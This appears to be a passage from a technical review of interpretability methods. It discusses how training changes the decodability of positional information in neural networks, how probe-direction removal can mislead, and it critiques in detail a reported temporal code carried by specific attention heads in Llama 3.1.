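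### When the untrained network scores higher

Training sometimes makes a quantity harder to decode. In Zuo and colleagues' networks, the last layer's adjacency score fell from nearly 1 before training to between 0.76 and 0.85 afterwards, depending on the task. But all four tasks require positional information, and the trained networks generally solved more than 90% of the test problems, so the weaker positional pattern doesn't mean that they had lost this information.

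One possible explanation is that training discards information the task does not need. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, trained image classifiers on pictures that varied independently in shape, texture and colour. The feature a network had to classify became easier to decode than in an untrained network, unless decoding accuracy was already at ceiling. The other features became harder to decode but stayed above chance.

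Training can make a feature less decodable even when the feature is useful for the task. When shape and colour both predicted the correct answer perfectly, one type of network came to represent colour almost perfectly, while shape became less decodable in some layers than it had been before training. The networks favoured whichever feature was easier to decode before training. By analogy, the position signal might weaken in a network that could solve its task from either position or content, if content were easier to use.

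Chi and colleagues similarly propose that their trained language model relies more on meaning than on position in its higher layers, which no longer followed the variance pattern of an untrained network. They did not test this explanation.

Training may also have made the information easier to use in one form and harder in another. *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does* (Zhang and Bowman, 2018) compared trained and untrained recurrent networks on two probing tasks. The untrained networks were better than every trained one at identifying the words next to a given word. They were only about three points behind the best trained network at part-of-speech tagging when the probe had all the available training data.

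With 1% of that data, the untrained network's tagging accuracy fell from 93.8% to 74.5%, while the best trained network's fell only from 97.0% to 94.8%. Zhang and Bowman infer that the probe had memorised combinations of words and their tags from the random states, which requires many examples. Training had removed some detail about neighbouring words and made the grammatical categories easier to read. A temporal probe should be fitted to training sets of several sizes, since two networks with the same score on the full data may differ greatly when examples are scarce.

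To find out whether training has discarded positional information or moved it, one can probe every layer, use nonlinear as well as linear probes, and check other tokens. It also helps to average the hidden states at each position over many texts. If the averages change clearly with position but probes score poorly on single states, the positional signal is still there and variation in content is obscuring it. If every probe scores at chance, training more likely discarded the information than moved it.

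Training gain is a poor measure of such declines because it has no lower limit, so the two raw scores are clearer. For example, a fall in R² from 0.98 to 0.90 gives a gain of −4.

### Testing whether the network uses the signal

Testing whether a network uses its information about time requires changing the hidden state and measuring the effect on the output, which none of these comparisons does. A signal can be essential even if training adds nothing to it. Training never changed the frozen random positional embeddings in Zhong and Andreas's networks, but they helped to supply the order that balancing parentheses requires. In Darade and Thorat's networks, by contrast, training made the quotient easier to decode at a place where blocking access to it made almost no difference.

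A common intervention removes or scales the hidden state along one direction w, a vector of length 1:

h′ = h + (a − 1)(h·w)w

Setting a to 0 removes the component along w, 0.5 halves it and 2 doubles it. If the component is normally far from zero, removing it produces a state that never occurs in ordinary use. Replacing the component with its average over all positions disturbs the state less and still removes the differences between positions along w.

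To move a hidden state from early to late, the difference between the average early and late states is a more natural choice for w than the weights of a linear probe, because a probe gives weight to some entries only to cancel noise in others. Two vectors that point in the same direction have a cosine of 1. In the reasoning study, the probe's weights had a median cosine of only 0.30 in LLaMA and 0.23 in Qwen with a vector almost identical to the difference between the average successful and failed states.

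Removing a single direction can be badly misleading. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, explains why with a hidden state that stores the same value y twice:

h = (y, y)

Setting the first entry to 0 makes a probe that uses it fail, but a new probe can recover y from the second entry without any loss. The network's performance collapses if it uses the first entry, even though the information is still present. Performance doesn't change if the network uses the second entry, even when the network depends completely on y.

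Jiang found this redundancy in small transformers and recurrent networks trained to track a running quantity, such as how deeply a sequence of brackets is nested. Probes refitted after the original direction was removed recovered nearly all their accuracy. In a transformer trained on brackets, probe accuracy was 1.000 before and after the removal, even though the removal reduced the network's task performance by almost a third. In a recurrent-style network called Mamba, trained to report whether a string contains an odd number of ones, probe accuracy was 0.987 before and 0.988 after.

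A stricter test removes the probe's direction, fits a new probe, removes its direction too, and repeats until no linear probe beats chance. Elazar and colleagues used this procedure on BERT. Jiang added a comparison with removing the same number of random directions, because deleting a large part of any hidden state harms performance. In two pretrained models adapted to the odd-or-even task, the procedure eliminated 71% and 89% of the above-chance accuracy, while removing random directions eliminated less than 3%. Removing only one direction had suggested that the representations hardly mattered.

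The larger removal also has limits. In the small networks trained on brackets, probes still beat chance after 100 of the 128 dimensions were removed, and removing that many random directions was itself destructive. Jiang therefore compared targeted and random removal at 32 directions. The transformer lost 83% of its above-chance accuracy when the targeted directions were removed and 4% when random ones were, though the random directions may not have matched the targeted ones in variance. A drop in performance shows that the network needs something in the removed directions, but not necessarily the quantity the probe was trained to predict.

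Linear removal can also miss a temporal signal. In an untrained transformer, position may affect only the size of the hidden state. A linear probe would then score zero, and the procedure would stop before removing anything. Testing whether a network uses such a signal requires changing the size of its hidden states directly.

The choice of layer also matters. In a 12-layer model that Jiang adapted to the bracket task, the probe was most accurate at layer 11, but removing its direction did the most damage at layer 7. In diffusion language models, by contrast, Rulli and colleagues found that shifting the progress signal changed the output at a late layer but mostly had no more effect than random shifts at early layers. When they shifted the states at layer 6, the probes' estimates drifted back towards their original values in later layers, except after the most extreme shifts. The later layers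 had apparently recomputed the signal from the input, so intervening only at an early layer would have missed the signal's effect on the output.

An intervention is most convincing when it changes behaviour in a specific, predicted way. A general loss of performance is weaker evidence. In Lin and colleagues' timing agents, for example, silencing random units did as much harm as silencing time cells. If an agent has learned to respond 40 steps after a tone, shifting its hidden state forward by the equivalent of 10 steps should make it respond 10 steps early, or 10 steps late if the shift is backward. Random shifts of the same size should not have these effects.

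## A worked case: the temporal code reported in Llama 3.1

Pink and colleagues report that Llama 3.1, a language model with RoPE, keeps a one-dimensional record of when it processed each passage of a long text, and that a single attention head retrieves this record when the model is asked which of two passages came first. Their controls include a shuffled text, a model with RoPE switched off, a randomly initialised copy and direct changes to the head's output. These controls support some parts of the claim much better than others.

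### The task and the proposed mechanism

Pink, Vo and colleagues (2024) introduced the task in *Assessing Episodic Memory in LLMs with Sequence Order Recall Tasks*. A person or model reads a long text, then sees two 50-word passages from it and has to say which came first.

For the newer study, the researchers recruited 97 members of the book website Goodreads who had finished the novel *The Murder of Roger Ackroyd* within the past 30 days. They gave 990 answers in total. The 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 judged 296 of the pairs the readers had judged. Each model's prompt contained the whole novel, about 93,000 tokens without dates or chapter numbers, followed by the question.

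Readers and models both did better when the passages were further apart. Readers were close to chance on nearby passages, while both models reached at least 70% on the most distant ones. The smaller model's accuracy did not differ significantly from the readers'. The shared effect of distance is weak evidence of a shared mechanism, because any noisy estimate of position would produce it. Noise is less likely to reverse the order of two passages when they are further apart.

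In their summary for ICML 2026, the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper, Pink and colleagues describe the record as an internal timeline. In the 8B model they trace it to head 11 of layer 8, and in the 70B model to head 21 of layer 14. As the model reads, the head's value vectors record how far the text has got. When the question repeats a passage, the head attends back to the place where the passage first appeared. The head's output is a weighted average of stored value vectors, so its component along any direction w is the same weighted average of their components:

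output · w = Σ aᵢ (vᵢ · w)

Here aᵢ is the attention weight on token i and vᵢ is that token's value vector. On average, 64% of the attention went to the passage's original tokens in the 8B model and 39% in the 70B model. The output therefore contains much of the time reading stored with the original passage, and later layers can compare the readings for the two passages. Any head that attends to the right passage will retrieve its time this way, provided that the head's value vectors contain the time.

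### The readout and the confounds it removes

To look for a temporal code in an attention head, Pink and colleagues averaged the head's value vectors over each 50-word segment and computed the first principal component across segments. They fitted this direction on a list of 60,000 random English nouns, which gave 1,200 segments. They applied it unchanged to five other documents: a House of Commons transcript and four shuffled versions of the novel. For each document, they measured the rank correlation between the segments' projections onto this direction and their true order.

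They repeated the procedure with the head's outputs for segments that reappeared in the question. To score well, a head had to order the segments along one fixed direction both where they first appeared and where they reappeared. In each model, one head scored far above the rest.

This design removes several confounds. A list of random nouns has no plot or developing topic, so a direction fitted to it cannot simply separate early chapters from late ones. Testing on other documents guards against mistaking aimless drift for a temporal code. The readout barely uses the labels, so it cannot memorise positions.

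A ridge regression, which does use them, picked out the same heads. It also had little capacity to memorise. Value vectors in these heads have 128 entries, so even an unpenalised regression could fit only about 11% of the variance in arbitrary labels for 1,200 segments, and the penalty here was heavy.

Word repetition remains a confound because it survives shuffling, and it is present even in the random nouns. A randomly ordered list in which no word appears twice would remove it.

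The readout also can't show that the code is one-dimensional, because a principal component is always a single direction and the head may encode time along other directions too.

### Shuffling the novel

Pink and colleagues also tested both models on four shuffled versions of the novel, each with its blocks of four sentences in random order. They drew 600 new pairs of passages from each version. Accuracy still rose with distance, and neither model did significantly worse than on the intact novel.

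In the shuffled novel, the plot no longer indicates a passage's position, so the models must have used something else. They probably didn't rely on having memorized the book either, since their training data is unlikely to have included it in this order. They may still use the plot when the novel is intact, because plot and position then agree.

The direction fitted on random nouns also works on a parliamentary transcript. Together, these results are strong evidence that the code does not depend on what the text is about. They are not evidence that the code is learned, because a position signal from the causal mask would produce the same results.

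### Switching off RoPE

To find out whether the code comes from RoPE, Pink and colleagues switched RoPE off in the trained 8B model and ran it on ten sequences of 94,000 random tokens. They fitted the first principal component on one sequence and tested it on the other nine. The value vectors contained more temporal information without RoPE than with it. For head 11 of layer 8, the component fitted without RoPE had a cosine of 0.69 with the original one.

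Unrelated directions in 128 dimensions would have a cosine of about 0.07, ignoring sign, so 0.69 is a substantial match. But the cosine was also 0.69 with RoPE on, so the mismatch with the original direction can't be attributed to RoPE. It may come from the switch to random tokens without the usual prompt. The directions with and without RoPE may also differ from each other, since each is 46 degrees from the original and they could be as much as 93 degrees apart. Reporting the cosine between the two would show how closely they agree.

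Ruscio and colleagues found a similar increase in other trained models. On 256-token texts, switching RoPE off in versions of Llama, Qwen and Mistral multiplied the absolute-position signal in their attention scores by 2.1 to 3.2. They suggest that RoPE's rotations normally obscure position information already present in the queries and keys.

The paper's measure is a share of the variance in the scores, so it could also rise simply because removing RoPE removes variation related to distance. The same doubt applies to the principal-component readout, since time can more easily become the main source of variation when other sources shrink.

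The causal mask stays in place when RoPE is off. Kim, Liu and colleagues (2025) prove in *Behind RoPE* that the mask can produce position-dependent attention patterns even without parameters. The RoPE test is therefore strong evidence only that the trained model does not need RoPE at run time to store this code. It does not show whether retrieval needs RoPE, because it covered only the stored value vectors. Pink and colleagues chose not to repeat the ordering task without RoPE because removing it changes the model's outputs too much for the accuracy to be interpretable.

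In *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings*, Gelberg, Eguchi and colleagues (2025) dealt with that problem by training the models a little further after removing RoPE. SmolLM, a model with 360 million parameters, recovered over 95% of its performance on standard tests within 5 billion tokens, or 0.8% of its original training.

Gelberg and colleagues also trained half-billion-parameter models from scratch on 16 billion tokens. A model trained without RoPE for only the last 2 billion tokens predicted text as well as one that kept RoPE throughout, and better than one that never had it. They argue that a model without RoPE starts with nearly even attention and is slow to develop a positional bias, whereas RoPE provides one from the start.

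Both studies suggest that a trained model can do without RoPE, but they measured different things. Gelberg and colleagues tested performance after further training and did not probe for position. Their models could have built a new positional code during that training, so the recovered performance is not evidence that the old code survived. Running the ordering task and the readout on Llama before and after removing RoPE and training it further would connect the two results.

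RoPE may still matter while the code is forming. Enouen and Galhotra swapped hidden states between prompts to test whether models retrieve a list item by its place or its content. Llama 3.1 relied more on place than on either of the two content-based methods they tested.

In their comparison of small models, training without RoPE in the layers that attend to the whole text lowered the ratio of place-based to content-based retrieval from 0.30 to 0.14. Limiting some layers to nearby tokens while keeping RoPE in every layer did not cause such a fall. The lists had only 20 items, so the results may not extend to a whole novel, but they are a reason not to conclude that Llama's code would have developed equally well without RoPE.

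### The untrained copy

Pink and colleagues also applied the readout to an 8B Llama with random weights. Its value vectors contained little temporal structure, though slightly more with RoPE on. They conclude that the code is "learned, not inherited from RoPE".

This appears to conflict with the finding of Chi and colleagues that a probe can recover position from a random transformer, in which the variance of the attention output shrinks as the text goes on. But the two experiments differ in almost every respect:

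| | Chi and colleagues | Pink and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Readout | Two-layer ReLU probe | First principal component |
| Data for fitting | Many random inputs | One random sequence |
| Length | 512 tokens | 94,000 tokens |
| Vectors | Full hidden states, 768 entries | Value vectors of single heads, 128 entries |
| Unit | Single tokens | Averages over segments |

Nobody has tested which of these differences is responsible, so the explanations that follow are unproven.

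The readout is the most likely cause. Position in a random transformer mainly affects variance, which a ReLU probe can use but a projection onto a fixed direction mostly cannot. A principal component also misses time unless time is the largest source of variation.

A linear probe also has less to use in an untrained Llama than in some other untrained transformers. Llama has no bias terms, and its MLPs multiply two projections of their input, so with random weights the MLPs add almost none of the constant vector that a probe can use in other networks.

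Fitting on a single sequence could make the problem worse. In a random network, the running average of the tokens drifts in a different direction in every sequence, so a component fitted to one sequence won't recover the order of tokens in another. Zuo and colleagues' neural probe may have failed on unfamiliar digits for a similar reason.

The difference in length, 512 versus 94,000, probably matters less than it appears to. An estimate based on the shrinking variance has a constant percentage error, so its rank correlation with the true order would be about the same at either length. The average eventually becomes small relative to the token's own vector, but in a network as wide as Llama this should take thousands of tokens. However, Chi and colleagues warn that late positions in very long inputs may be hard to infer.

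A single head has only 128 entries, but that can't explain the conflict by itself. If the entries were independent and kept the size signal, an estimate of position from them would have a typical error of 12.5%, which is still accurate enough for a rank correlation of about 0.87 (a calculation, not a published measurement).

However, a head computes its value vectors from normalised hidden states, which have lost most of the size signal. Chi and colleagues also normalised the states before their probe, so normalisation cannot be the whole explanation either. The remaining signal may be harder to detect in 128 entries than in 768. Averaging over segments is a less likely explanation, since it reduces the noise from individual tokens.

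A small ReLU probe, fitted to the random Llama's value vectors on several of the 94,000-token sequences and tested on new ones, would settle whether the readout explains the conflict. It does if the probe recovers the order where the principal component fails. If the probe fails too, repeating the test at 512 tokens, and separately on full hidden states, would show whether sequence length or the choice of vectors is responsible. The same probes should also be fitted to the trained model and to at least ten random copies, including some with weights as large as the trained ones. Pink and colleagues describe only one random copy and show its scores as heat maps, so readers can't calculate the gain from training.

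Success with the ReLU probe would narrow the claim that the code is learned, but not refute it. Training would then have arranged existing information along a prominent direction instead of supplying that information. This control moderately supports the idea that training created such a direction, but gives very little support to the stronger idea that an untrained Llama contains no information about position.

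### Removing and amplifying the direction

To test whether the models use the code, Pink and colleagues removed the component along the time direction from the head's output. They did this only at the tokens of the two repeated passages, so the models' processing of the novel was unaffected. Accuracy fell by 10 to 15 percentage points in both models, to near the 50% expected from guessing.

In the 8B model, they repeated the test on every head, each time removing that head's own principal direction. Only the removal from head 11 of layer 8 made a significant difference, so the damage was specific to that head. In the 70B model, they tested 180 heads, and removing the direction from some of the others improved accuracy.

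They also multiplied the component by various factors. Multiplying it by 1.75, for example, makes the gap between the two passages' time readings 1.75 times as wide, which should make their order easier for later layers to detect. Scaling the component raised the 8B model's accuracy by as much as 9%. General disruption is a less plausible explanation for a gain in accuracy than for a loss, but 9% is the best result from a range of factors and may be somewhat of an overestimate.

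A more specific test would swap the two passages' components along the time direction. If later layers use this direction to determine the order, the model should tend to give the opposite answer. Pink and colleagues changed both passages in the same way, so their results show that the direction affects the answer, but not that its value determines which passage the model places first. Still, the removal and amplification results together are good evidence that the models use the code, and this part of the claim is better supported than the part about learning.

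The result may apply mainly to long texts. In a preliminary experiment with *The Picture of Dorian Gray*, the 8B model had to put four passages in order. With 25,000 words of context, removing the head cut the rank correlation from 0.31 to 0.11. With 500 words, it fell only from 0.63 to 0.54, so the model evidently has other ways to order passages in a short text.

Ruscio and colleagues likewise found position information spread widely in a smaller Llama. When they removed the residual-stream direction that best predicted position, the position signal in attention scores fell by only 3%. They used short texts and didn't test an ordering task, so their result doesn't rule out that a long-text ordering task depends on one direction in one head. But it suggests that the timeline is only one of several places where such models represent position.

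Pink and colleagues looked for the same mechanism in Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, using texts of 8,000 tokens. One head again stood out in each model. Removing it lowered accuracy from 60% to 50% in Mistral and from 65% to 60% in Qwen. They removed the head's entire contribution instead of one direction, so the drops in accuracy could come from losing other information the head retrieves, such as the content of the passages.
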